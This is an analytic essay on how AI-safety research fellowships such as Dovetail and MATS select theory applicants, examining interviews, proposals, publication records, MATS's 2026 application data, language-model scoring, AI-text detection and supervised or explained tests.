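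Fellows in a later group got further. One of Dovetail's suggested projects was about the theorem on policies and world models. According to *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion*, Santiago Cifuentes extended this theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. The work became a paper. Several other fellows gave talks that mainly introduced or reviewed existing theory.

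Dovetail treats the fellowship as part of the selection. Altair described the first one as an extended work trial, and in 2025 Dovetail offered ten-week fellowships that could be extended to one year. A mistaken choice therefore does less harm, so the earlier selection steps don't have to be very accurate.

The 2024 and 2026 rounds both took applications on a rolling basis, which makes choosing harder. In 2026 Dovetail accepted people as they applied, up to 17 May, so it might have had to decide on someone in April without knowing who would apply in May. Mentors who do this need a fixed standard, because they can't compare all the proposals and take the best five.

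### What a conversation can reveal

Suppose an interviewer and an applicant are discussing the theorem that one can infer the whole environment from a policy that can achieve enough goals. To make the set of goals more plausible, the applicant suggests keeping only those that an agent can achieve within ten steps of a fixed starting point.

The interviewer describes two worlds that differ only in the contents of a room eleven steps away, too far for anything in it to affect whether the agent achieves a goal in time. The same policy works equally well in both worlds, so nobody could tell from the policy which world it was made for. One applicant might insist that a good enough agent would know about the room anyway. Another might see that the claim has to be weaker, and propose that we can learn from the policy only what happens within ten steps.

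If the applicant is stuck, the interviewer can offer a hint, such as replacing the ten steps with one. A policy for one-step goals can't reveal anything about what happens after the first action. An applicant who sees this and works back up to ten steps has used a small hint to solve the larger problem, as fellows have to do after most meetings with a mentor.

A written answer might contain only the corrected claim, so the mentor couldn't tell whether the applicant found it in a minute, needed a week, or gave up an earlier version only after a friend objected. Gao had this difficulty with the ELK questions, where an applicant could have remembered an implication instead of working it out. In an interview, the mentor can change the example and ask again, which also helps check whether the applicant wrote any earlier answers.

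The drawback is that the mentor can't easily compare applicants. Suppose one person solves the room problem unaided in 15 minutes and another solves it in five after two hints. It isn't obvious who did better, and the second person may have received the hints only because the interviewer was impatient. Comparison is even harder when each applicant has a different project, as at Dovetail. A mentor can make comparison easier by starting every interview with the same question and giving the same prepared hints in the same order.

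Interviews also favour confident speakers. Someone who answers immediately and sounds certain may make a better impression than someone who pauses to check a step, although checking is the more useful habit for writing proofs. Interviews also disadvantage applicants who are working in a second language or who need more time to develop their best ideas. Dovetail's original sequence allowed for this fairly well, since applicants had hours to think before the mentors questioned them about the proposal. Without the last interview, the mentors no longer see how applicants respond to criticism of a plan they have considered carefully.

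How much these drawbacks matter depends on the mentor. Dovetail expects to meet its fellows two to five times a week, especially at the start, so talking about half-formed mathematics is a large part of the job. For Hubinger, who warned applicants that mentoring would be hands-off, a good conversation would be weaker evidence of how the fellowship would go.

### Proposals for a project

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine ask for project ideas during the application itself. Their MATS stream is about strategy, not theory, and studies how people might gradually lose economic and political power as AI replaces their labour. MATS's *Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine* lists three possible projects:

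- a model of this process that researchers could use to monitor it;
- ways of redistributing wealth that would last longer than a universal basic income;
- technical means of prolonging the period in which people working with AI do better than AI alone.

Applicants either sharpen one of these into a more specific question that reflects their own interests, or propose a project of their own.

Sharpening a project is difficult. For the first project, Drago and Laine want indicators that distinguish permanent replacement of workers from temporary displacement, and ask what evidence would show that automation was not the cause. A weak applicant might propose to study employment in jobs exposed to AI. A better one might compare two occupations that recessions affect equally but that differ in their exposure to AI, and state in advance that an equal fall in hiring in both would count against automation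 as the cause.

The mentors can compare people who refined the same project, because they all started from the same place. An original proposal is harder to compare, but it is better evidence of research taste, since the applicant had to find the question. Dovetail's method falls between the two. The project comes out of a conversation, so the mentors know they can supervise it, but they can't be sure how much credit the applicant deserves if it turns out to be a good choice.

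Altair's experience suggests two other weaknesses of selecting by proposal. He was struck by how little writing skill has to do with research skill, so a clear proposal may partly reflect skill at writing rather than research. He also let people work on whatever interested them most, and his four fellows ended up on four different projects. They collaborated less as a result, and he struggled to follow all the work. He later thought some of them would have been equally happy with another project. Selecting each person for their own proposal risks the same problem.

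Some evidence from MATS suggests that the quality of a research plan is only weakly related to the quality of the fellow who wrote it. MATS fellows write a plan during the programme, and reviewers grade it. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026) compared these grades with mentors' ratings of the same fellows over three rounds of 72 to 98 fellows each, and found rank correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. The grades were even less closely related to whether a fellow later published.

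These figures cover every track. Range restriction probably lowered them, because all the fellows had already passed selection. The reviewers may also have valued different things from the mentors. Scores from the most recent marking scheme, which was the most ambitious in scope, matched the mentors' judgements least. At Dovetail, the people who read the proposals will also supervise the work, which should help. But a mentor who relies on proposals is still assuming a link between planning and performance that MATS could barely detect in its own fellows.

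### Publications and other past work

Applicants to the singular learning theory stream do less new work than applicants to any of these. Singular learning theory is a mathematical account of learning in models, such as neural networks, where many different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. Dan Murfet and Jesse Hoogland run the stream, and by default they look for publications as evidence of research ability, according to MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*. For theoretical projects, they want research experience in a field such as mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. They don't expect applicants to know singular learning theory, but ask those who pass the first round to read about it.

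A paper can represent a year of work, far more than any test could require, and the applicant doesn't have to produce anything new. It is also direct evidence that the person can finish something. Past work can dominate interviews as well. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant recalls that mentors were most interested in two earlier projects, a benchmark for making models forget dangerous knowledge and work on testing AI autonomy, and asked much less about a survey paper on AI deception. Those mentors were not choosing theorists, though, and a more conceptual mentor might have asked about the survey first.

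MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026) tested whether application data could predict which fellows would publish after the programme. The AUC was between 0.72 and 0.78 in each of four rounds. In the two rounds where reviewers had scored applicants' publication records, that score contributed most to the prediction. But MATS tested each model on the same fellows it had used to build it, which inflates the results. One round had only 21 fellows, and its AUC could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.56 to 0.97. It is also unsurprising that people who have published before publish again.

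Mentors' ratings are harder to predict. In MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, reviewers' scores for publication record, research independence, technical execution and motivation together explained 16% of the variation in ratings in one round and 18% in another, equivalent to a useful correlation of about 0.4. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) found no single feature that strongly predicted ratings in every round. It concluded that applications could at best identify the people least likely to succeed, and that ranking the top fifth was largely guesswork.

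Selecting by publications works badly for the people Dovetail hopes to find, some of whom are still undergraduates. It can also miss experienced people, because researchers in agent foundations often post their results on LessWrong and never send them to a journal. Across its theory track, MATS gives less weight to background than to a demonstrated ability to do hard formal work, ideally with something written that mentors can read. An unpublished proof would meet this standard, but reviewing it takes time.

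### Demski's product

Mentors have to weigh an applicant's strengths against their weaknesses, whether they choose by interview, past work or project proposal. Abram Demski treats fit as roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill, according to MATS's *Abram Demski*.

Suppose a mentor marks both skills out of ten. One applicant gets 8 for philosophy and 2 for mathematics, and another gets 5 for each. Both total 10, but the products are 16 and 25, so the balanced applicant is the better fit. Under this rule, improving the weaker skill also helps more. Another point in mathematics would raise the first applicant's product from 16 to 24, while another in philosophy would raise it only to 18.

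To apply the rule, a test has to give separate marks for mathematical and philosophical skill, since a single grade for an essay or proof can't be split afterwards. For example, an applicant could read a theorem about when one agent can trust another. The mathematical mark would depend on whether they could find a gap in the proof, and the philosophical mark on whether they noticed, say, that the theorem assumes the trusted agent's goals never change, and could explain why that matters.

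Multiplying marks also requires a scale with a meaningful zero. If one applicant gets 9 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 10 and another gets 4 and 4, the products are 18 and 16, so the first applicant wins. On a scale from 0 to 9, the same applicants would get 8 and 1, and 3 and 3. The products would then be 8 and 9, so the second applicant would win. Adding the marks would put the first applicant ahead on both scales. A mentor who wants to multiply therefore has to decide what counts as no skill, perhaps being unable to follow any step of a simple proof.

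Even with good scales, the product is too sensitive to small errors to settle close cases. If each mark could be off by one point, the applicant with 8 and 2 might really have 9 and 3 (a product of 27), and the applicant with two fives might really have two fours (a product of 16).

Demski doesn't apply the rule strictly either. He accepts that a very one-sided applicant could still be an acceptable fit, though he also lists the ability to read and write proofs as essential. The rule also treats each fellow as if they worked alone. A philosopher who scores 8 and 2 and a mathematician who scores 2 and 8 might do well together if each could follow enough of the other's work. Another mentor on MATS's theory track, who works on interpretability, chose a group with varied strengths, some outstanding in one respect and others good all-rounders, and thought it had worked quite well.

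## The 2026 MATS research-taste test and what its scores predicted

Most of the evidence on these tests so far comes from the accounts of individual mentors and applicants. A public analysis of the summer 2026 MATS round gives figures covering every applicant, and also compares earlier fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The work test it covers in most detail was for applicants to empirical streams. Theory streams did not use it, but the analysis shows what a programme can learn about a test by keeping the scores.

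MATS's analysis is dated 10 May 2026 and names no author. MATS's *Summer 2026* confirms the size of the round and that applicants might face work tests, but it doesn't mention the analysis. The analysis is very likely genuine, because its data include each stream's ranking of its applicants, which only MATS would have. A language model probably did some of the work, because the technical notes cite a file called CLAUDE.md, the usual name for instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant. That may be why several written summaries contradict the tables beside them.

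### Who applied and who got in

MATS received 2,203 applications and made 126 offers. People could choose several tracks, and MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts them in every track they chose:

| Stage | Everyone | Chose theory | Chose empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 687 | 1,683 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 600 | 1,592 |
| Reached stream review | 804 | 229 | 638 |
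| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 75 | 147 |
| Offered a place | 126 | 36 | 107 |

The 36 offers in the theory column may not all be for theory streams. Someone who chose both the theory and empirical tracks and joined an interpretability stream appears in both columns. Only 19 of the 126 offers went to people who had not chosen the empirical track, so at least 17 of the 36 went to people who had chosen both. The number of new theorists could be well below 36.

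The figures show theory applicants getting through more easily than empirical applicants at only one stage, although according to the summary under the table they did so at most stages. At that stage, streams ranked 33% of the theory applicants who reached them, compared with 23% of the empirical applicants. Theory applicants did worse at every other stage, and 48% of those ranked got an offer, compared with 73% of ranked empirical applicants. Perhaps theory streams had fewer places to fill, or ranked more people than they could take.

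### How a language model scored applications

Before the streams saw anyone, a language model graded each applicant's materials against written rubrics. For the empirical track, MATS combined the grades into a score from 0 to 4:

score = 0.50 × (research skills × relevance) + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Relevance is 1 if the applicant's research experience directly matches the streams they want, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.6 if it is distant.

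Suppose a pure mathematician gets 4 for research skills in a distant field, 4 for mathematics, 1 for each kind of engineering and 3 for soft skills, for a total of 2.21. A competent engineer with 3 for research skills in a directly relevant field, 1 for mathematics, 3 for each kind of engineering and 3 for soft skills gets 2.86. Mathematics makes up only 7% of the score, so full marks in it add little to the total.

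MATS chose these weights by judgement. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* reports the weights that would best have predicted who got ranked, with 23% on mathematics and nothing on machine-learning engineering. These weights raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.71, but that overstates the improvement, because MATS fitted them to the same 480 applicants it tested them on, only 65 of whom were ranked. Giving all five grades equal weight worked as well as MATS's original formula, so the exact weights seem to matter little for this pool, though they would matter more for a pool of pure mathematicians.

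The language model also advised each stream on its applicants. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the model recommended advancing 97.7% of the applicants whom streams later ranked. But it recommended advancing 91% of all applicants, so random recommendations at the same rate would have included about 91% of the ranked ones. The strength of its recommendations was more informative. Streams ranked 5.9% of the applicants it strongly recommended, 2.1% of those it weakly recommended and 0.7% of those it advised against. However, streams could see the advice and may have followed it.

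### The nanobot test

Many empirical streams asked their applicants to take a two-part test of research taste about a fictional scenario involving nanobots. An applicant to the following round took a taste test of about 90 minutes, which may have used the same scenario. According to *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, the test mainly involved coming up with hypotheses and deciding which follow-ups to prioritise, and it seemed intended to find people who could reason well without becoming overconfident or fixating on irrelevant details.

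In an invented question of this kind, a company's nanobots start to fail twice as often in the same week that the company updates their software and moves production to a new factory. The company can run only one experiment. It could test the new software on a much larger batch from the new factory, or the old software on a small batch from the new factory. A strong applicant picks the small batch because it helps to show whether the software or the factory is to blame, and might also ask whether the update changed how the nanobots report failures. A weak applicant picks the large batch because more data seems better, though it would only confirm that the failures are real.

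Either 393 or 394 people took the real test, depending on the page. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives these results, here without the 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI:

| Tier | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 46 | 21% |
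| Below expectations | 50 | 35 | 12% |

Applicants in the top tier were about four times as likely to be ranked as those in the bottom tier. But the AUC was only 0.63, and the scores of ranked and unranked applicants overlapped a lot. Ranked applicants had a median score of 54, and a quarter of the unranked applicants scored above 55.

The application score had an AUC of 0.62 for the same people, similar to the taste test's, but the comparison is biased towards the taste test. Range restriction mainly affects the application score, because MATS had already used it to reject most of the weaker applicants. Mentors who asked for the taste test presumably also looked at the results, so some of the test's AUC may just reflect mentors acting on the scores.

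The taste score and the application score were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so if both carry some information about whom mentors want, they should predict better together. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the taste score raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.67. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from slightly below zero to about 0.10, so the taste score could add nothing or be quite useful.

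One question on the application form, which asked applicants to rank AI risks, did nearly as well as the whole test. MATS scored how closely each applicant's order matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports an AUC of 0.61 for this question among empirical applicants who had reached the streams. The question takes little effort to ask, but its scoring openly rewards agreement with whoever wrote the reference order. A mentor in conceptual research would have good reason to worry about that, since the stream might need someone with a well-argued unusual view.

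MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports a correlation of 0.64 between the test's two parts. Part 1 alone predicted rankings as well as both parts together, and the analysis suggests dropping one part.

The test was optional for streams, so its takers were not a random sample. They had higher application scores than the other empirical applicants who reached the streams, and streams ranked 26% of them, compared with 11% of the rest. According to the analysis, this inflated the test's AUC, but it isn't obvious why it would. The application score had a lower AUC among the takers (0.62) than among everyone who reached the streams (0.68), as expected in a group with less variation. The taste score was almost unrelated to the application score, so selecting takers by application score could have either raised or lowered the taste score's AUC.

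The uneven take-up does distort another result. MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* counts how many of five measures, including the taste test, put each applicant above the median. Streams ranked 16 of the 24 applicants who were above the median on all five and 8 of the 91 who were above it on none. But a missing score was treated as not above the median, so nobody could reach five without taking the taste test, and applicants who took it were more likely to be ranked anyway.

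### Predicting a mentor's choice and predicting good research

There is no evidence yet on whether the test predicts good research. The figures above are all about whom mentors chose, and mentors may choose badly. To find out, MATS would have to compare the scores with the fellows' later work. The analysis was done before the summer programme began in June, so it has no ratings for anyone who took the nanobot test.

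For three earlier rounds, MATS did compare applications with mentors' later ratings. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports R² values of 0.08, 0.34 and 0.26, based on 57, 67 and 55 fellows respectively. R² is the share of the variation in ratings that a formula based on the application data can account for. The summary below the table gives this share as consistently less than 25% across rounds, but it was higher in two of the three.

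But the summary may be closer to the truth than the table, because a formula with many inputs will fit a small group partly by chance. MATS seems to have used five inputs in the earliest round and nine in each of the other two. With groups this small, random inputs would produce an average R² of about 0.09, 0.14 and 0.17 in the three rounds. The standard correction for this reduces the three results to roughly 0, 0.23 and 0.12. The sample sizes are also uncertain, because MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* lists the same regressions with 37, 58 and 55 fellows.

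Little evidence suggests that a language model reads applications any better. For two earlier rounds, MATS had a model sort the skills on each fellow's résumé into familiar, applied and expert, then counted the skills in each group. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* reports that these counts explained 5% and 6% of the variation in mentors' ratings, hardly more than three random numbers would. Human reviewers' scores from the older central review explained about three times as much. The full 2026 rubrics may do better because they are more detailed than these counts, but MATS has not applied them to past fellows.

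The 2026 application score also poorly predicted scores on a test MATS did not design. A group of Anthropic and OpenAI mentors set a five-hour engineering task, and 87 applicants completed it. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a rank correlation of 0.05 between the two scores, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.26. Range restriction probably lowered this figure, since all 87 had passed several filters.

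### The coding test that predicted admission

The gap between predicting selection and predicting performance was clearest for CodeSignal, a standard coding test that MATS used in the same three rounds. Its scores predicted who got in, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78, but MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that their correlations with mentors' later ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. The average across about 200 fellows was −0.09 ± 0.14.

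The way programmes select people could produce much of what MATS calls a paradox. Suppose nine applicants each score 1, 2 or 3 for coding and 1, 2 or 3 for judgement, with one applicant for each combination, and their performance is the sum of the two scores. The programme admits the six who total at least 4. Among all nine applicants, each extra point for coding goes with one extra point of performance on average. Among the six fellows, it goes with only half a point, because the only fellow who scored 1 for coding scored 3 for judgement.

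The detailed ratings fit this explanation. In the round where the correlation was −0.18, coding scores correlated at −0.33 with both knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but at only −0.08 with how well fellows carried out their research. Mentors may have accepted some strong coders despite doubts about the rest of their applications.

The evidence suggests that a higher coding score is a poor reason to prefer one admissible applicant to another, though it doesn't show that coding ability is useless. The analysis recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. In the next round, MATS still tested empirical applicants on code, but with a different task, about evaluating the output of language models.

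*Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive* describes a fellowship where selection explains less of the scores' failure to predict. In each of its two spring rounds, a Yale student group interviewed 22 people and admitted most applicants, so the fellows' scores should have varied nearly as much as the applicants'. But one commenter suggested that the people who apply may already be much alike.

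### What a mentor's rating measures

Mentors' ratings are themselves an imperfect measure of research quality. Mentors rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the ratings that captures as much of their variation as possible. This average would capture 25% of the variation if the four ratings were unrelated and 100% if they always moved together. In four rounds it captured between 60% and 69%, with nearly equal weights on all four ratings, which is about what a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 between every pair of ratings would produce.

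MATS attributes this to the halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every mark. It could also be partly real, since someone who knows a field well will probably do better research in it. Either way, the ratings are weak evidence of whether a particular test measured what it was meant to. If a mathematics test predicted ratings, nobody could tell whether the high scorers proved more theorems or impressed their mentors. The same mentors also chose most of these fellows, and people tend to judge their own choices favorably.

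There is no obviously better measure. Grades for fellows' research plans had almost no relation to mentors' ratings or to later publications. Publications also take time, and will often take longer for theorists. Only 14% of the fellows from the winter 2026 round had published anything when the analysis appeared.

### Summaries that contradict the tables

Anyone designing a selection process from this analysis should check the tables first, because its most consequential mistake concerns a minimum score. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides the applicants in stream review into ten groups by application score. Streams ranked 19%, 7%, 30% and 2% of the applicants in the four lowest groups. A cut-off at the 30th percentile would have removed 32 of the 130 ranked applicants, about a quarter of the people mentors wanted. Yet the summary describes the chance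 of being ranked as close to zero in the bottom groups, and suggests that a cut-off around the 30th to 40th percentile would not lose anyone with a real chance.

Some of them may have reached the streams by special routes, but that would only strengthen the case against the cut-off. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* follows 14 people who had trained under Neel Nanda and failed the central review. Streams ranked eight of them anyway, probably through Nanda's own selection process. The same page calls another special route, for people with very high coding scores, a clear success because streams ranked five of its 14 entrants and none of the 14 lowest-scoring regular entrants. But the average application score was 2.55 for the special entrants and 0.06 for the comparison group, so the special entrants would probably have done better regardless of their coding ability.

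The claim that the quality of fellows has not changed also looks doubtful. Average ratings moved little, but MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* shows that the share of fellows rated 8 or higher rose from 25% in summer 2025 to 40% in winter 2026, when MATS first centralised part of the review. Chance alone would seldom produce a difference this large. But the mentors and applicants had also changed, so the new review may not be the cause.

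### What applies to theory streams

The result most relevant to theorists may come from the writing test for policy and governance applicants, which was probably closer to a conceptual essay question than the nanobot scenario was. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* gives the writing test an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. Ranked and unranked applicants both averaged 3.2, although one summary describes the ranked applicants' scores as visibly higher. Only 82 people took the test and 16 of them were ranked, so its true AUC could be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.69. The result is weak evidence against written tests, but it does not support the idea that they work better than multiple-part exercises like the nanobot one.

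The value of mathematics is harder to judge from these data. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* reports that, among interpretability streams, the mathematics grade best predicted who was ranked. According to the summary, AI control streams counted mathematics strongly against applicants, but the table shows a slight preference for it. Theory streams probably value mathematics at least as much as interpretability streams do. If so, a theory programme that used the empirical formula, which gives mathematics a 7% weight, would turn away people its mentors wanted.

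Individual theory streams ranked too few applicants to test this. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares each stream's order of preference with the empirical application score. The correlation was 0.15 for Demski's 13 ranked applicants, zero for Murfet and Hoogland's five and −0.52 for ARC's six. ARC's figure is weak evidence that the stream rejected the score, because six people in random order would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in three. The language model had advised Demski's stream to advance 49 applicants and reject 11, and all 13 applicants the stream ranked were among the 49. If the stream had ignored the advice, that would still happen by chance about one time in 20.

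A single theory mentor also can't fix this by keeping better records. Suppose scores on an essay question have a correlation of 0.3 with later performance among admitted fellows. The mentor would need results for about 85 fellows to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it, which would take seven years for a stream that took four fellows in each of three rounds a year. Several theory streams could collect enough results much sooner by setting the same question and marking it in the same way, though mentors who disagree about what good theory looks like would first have to agree on the question.

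## Take-home answers when applicants can use AI

Most of these tests are take-homes, and mentors who grade them can no longer safely assume that the applicant did the work. As of December 2026, AI systems can prove theorems far harder than any a mentor would set. In November, Anthropic released an AI proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns functions that control the spacing of prime numbers. It then released an AI proof of Valiant's conjecture, which complexity theorists have treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), OpenAI released its own proof of Valiant's conjecture later the same day.

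Valiant's conjecture compares the determinant and the permanent of a table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n table, both are sums of an enormous number of terms, but the determinant has a shortcut, and the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows only like a power of n. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, and both AI proofs show that the number of steps it needs grows faster than any power of n.

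The majority-vote proof about 1,024 rules is trivial by comparison, and so is finding out why it fails for infinitely many rules. A correct take-home proof therefore no longer shows that the applicant could have found it without AI.

Setting harder problems further reduces the share of correct proofs that are applicants' own work. Suppose 40 people apply and four of them can solve the problem unaided. If ten of the others submit correct proofs from an AI system, the mentor receives 14 correct proofs, four of which are the applicants' own work. If the mentor switches to a problem that only one applicant can solve unaided, and the same ten people still submit correct AI proofs, only one correct proof in 11 is the applicant's own work.

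Essays and distillations have the same weakness, because an AI system can summarise a paper without its jargon, or list six failed schemes for making diamond and identify the line of the program where each one breaks. Research judgement is a partial exception, since even the best model in the *TASTE* study matched experts' preferences between proposals less often than other researchers did.

### The MATS rule and the 2026 data

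MATS bans applicants from using language models unless a test or form explicitly permits them. It monitors applications for breaches and may disqualify people who break the rule. By contrast, one team at Anthropic explicitly allows AI tools in its take-home for performance engineers, who make programs run faster on AI chips, because engineers use these tools at work.

MATS also has data on how many applicants use AI. In the summer 2026 round it ran their written answers through Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates how much of a text an AI system wrote. According to MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, 772 of the 2,104 applicants with enough text to analyse (37%) had at least one answer that scored 0.9 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The rate varied a lot between parts of the application:

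| Text | Number analysed | Scored 0.9 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a top-three choice | 1,977 | 22% |
| Writing samples | 685 | 9% |
| Empirical track questions | 1,588 | 35% |
| Policy and strategy questions | 407 | 43% |
| Technical governance questions | 347 | 51% |

None of these questions was specific to theory. The low rate for writing samples may be because many applicants had written them earlier for another purpose.

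Streams ranked 5.1% of the applicants whose reasons for their top three choices got a high AI score, compared with 9.7% of those whose reasons scored zero. The analysis describes this as an implicit penalty that seems to work, but it couldn't establish whether reviewers marked AI text down or the answers were worse. Across the whole pool, the AI score only weakly predicted who got ranked (AUC 0.57). The analysis recommended a more explicit policy for the following round, so some of these applicants may not have realised they were doing anything wrong.

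The research-taste test for empirical applicants gives a better idea of how much AI can raise a score. The 24 people whom MATS flagged for cheating with AI averaged 64.2, about the same as the 55 people in the top tier, who averaged 64.4. Yet streams ranked only three of the 24, compared with 26 of the 55. Scores could not distinguish the two groups, so the streams probably relied on MATS's flag or on other parts of the application.

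The analysis doesn't describe how MATS caught these people. If MATS checked suspiciously good answers most closely, the average for everyone who used AI could be lower than 64.2. Anyone MATS missed is still in one of the ordinary tiers, perhaps the top one. The 24 are also included in the test's AUC of 0.63. No stream ranked 21 of them, and most of those 21 scored high, so the AUC would probably be slightly higher without them.

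### Why a flag is not proof

Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested Pangram and three other detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago working paper. They used 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020 and versions of the same passages by each of four AI models. At a cut-off of 0.9, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.6% and 3.8% of the AI ones, depending on the model. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 0.7% of the human passages at every cut-off, and an open-source detector flagged about 90% of the human passages.

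Pangram wrongly flagged none of the 1,992 passages in the Chicago study, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.15%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag at most eight of the roughly 5,000 answers MATS analysed, far too few to explain the 37%. But the Chicago passages were news articles, blog posts, reviews, novels and résumés whose writers had no AI to help them edit. MATS warns that false positives are especially likely for applicants who are not native English speakers and use ChatGPT or Grammarly to edit their own text. Pangram could correctly detect AI wording in such an answer even if all the ideas were the applicant's own, so a mentor could be wrong to conclude that the reasoning came from a machine.

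For theory, a text detector's failure to catch AI use matters more than its false alarms. An applicant can ask a model for a proof, read it, and write it out in their own words, leaving no AI-written text to detect. The mentor mainly wants to know where the argument came from, but a detector examines only the prose.

The reliability of a flag also depends on how many applicants use AI. Suppose a detector catches every AI-written answer and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If ten of 500 applicants used AI, the detector flags those ten and about five honest applicants, so a third of the flags are wrong. If 185 used AI, only about three of roughly 188 flags are wrong. A stream that attracts mostly honest applicants should therefore trust a flag less.

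Jabarian and Imas recommend that an institution decide what rate of false positives it can accept, then set the detector's cut-off to stay below that rate. Only the Pangram detector could meet a limit of 0.5% and still catch nearly all the AI text. Even this limit would allow about 25 false flags among 5,000 honest answers. That seems acceptable if a flag leads to a conversation with the applicant, but not if it leads straight to rejection. The figures need regular checking because the study used models from 2025, and Jabarian and Imas expect detectors and evasion tools to keep changing.

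### How human screeners treated AI-written essays

Graders may penalise AI-written text even if no rule tells them to. Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025), in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, studied a real selection round in 2023 at a non-profit that offers two-year teaching fellowships in rural Ghana. The experiment covered 697 of the roughly 1,030 applications and had four steps:

1. Each applicant answered six essay questions.
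2. A human screener and OpenAI's model GPT-4 both graded every answer from 1 to 5 against written criteria.
3. Random assignment decided which grades counted: the screener's alone, the screener's after seeing GPT-4's suggestions, or GPT-4's alone.
4. Applicants with at least 18 of the 30 points could attend a day of exercises and interviews. Different assessors, who didn't know which group an applicant was in, then decided who received an offer.

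Awuah and colleagues also used Pangram, with a stricter cut-off of 0.99, and classified 45% of the essays as AI-written. About 60% of applicants had at least one such essay, and 32% had an application that was AI-written throughout. As a check, they ran the detector on essays from the previous year, before ChatGPT was available, and none scored above 0.44.

At first, the screeners gave AI-written essays about as large a bonus as GPT-4 did. As they read more applications, they seem to have learned to recognise these essays, and the bonus fell by about half. Screeners who could see GPT-4's grades also overrode them about eight percentage points more often when the essay was AI-written. The grading criteria didn't mention AI use, so the screeners had in effect added a criterion.

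This probably didn't improve the screeners' choices. When only their grades counted, 21% of applicants received an offer. The rate was about 17 percentage points higher when only GPT-4's grades counted, and not significantly higher when screeners saw its suggestions. GPT-4 graded more generously and let more people through, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because about 49% of its 50 or so top-ranked applicants received offers, compared with 32% of the screeners' top-ranked applicants.

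The screeners may still have been right to be suspicious. They differed from GPT-4 in other ways, and two of them gave the same answer the same grade only 44% of the time. Applicants also chose whether to use AI, so the experiment can't isolate its effect. And writing an essay is much closer to a theorist's work than to a teacher's, so a good teacher may write a dull essay about education. Still, a mentor who wants AI use to count against applicants should put it in the marking scheme and tell them beforehand. Otherwise the penalty will depend on who reads the application and how many others they have already read.

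### Supervised tests

A ban on AI is easiest to enforce when someone can watch the applicants work. The assessment day in Ghana allowed this, with a problem-solving exercise, a group activity, a mock lesson and an interview. But only 247 of the 494 people who qualified attended, as many couldn't make the fixed dates, which the organisation often set at short notice. An alignment fellowship that recruits internationally would have a worse attendance problem, and would disproportionately lose applicants with jobs, children or a long way to travel.

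Holding the test over a video call avoids the travel but weakens supervision. Tristan Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a live interview question at Anthropic that was meant to require more problem-solving than knowledge. One Claude model beat the first part and a later one beat the second. Anthropic kept using the question because its other live questions were no more resistant to AI. A mentor would therefore have to control what is on the applicant's screen, and even then the applicant could keep a second device out of view.

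A well-supervised test measures what someone can do alone in an hour or two. This is a rather artificial ability for a theorist, since research problems take weeks and fellows will have AI systems to help. Such a test also favours people who have recently sat mathematics exams. It probably works best as a short check on basic skills, such as following a simple proof and finding a gap in it.

### Asking applicants to explain their answers

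A mentor can ask applicants to explain what they submitted instead of trying to keep AI out. STOC (the Symposium on Theory of Computing), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying this with research papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says this is because AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years, and STOC now lists 1,665.

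STOC's *Call for Papers* allows authors to use language models but requires them to disclose any substantive use. They must also submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears and explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the hardest steps. They may use AI tools to help with the slides but not to give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. This is in tension with the explanation of the policies, which describes the paper, not the video, as the main thing under review.

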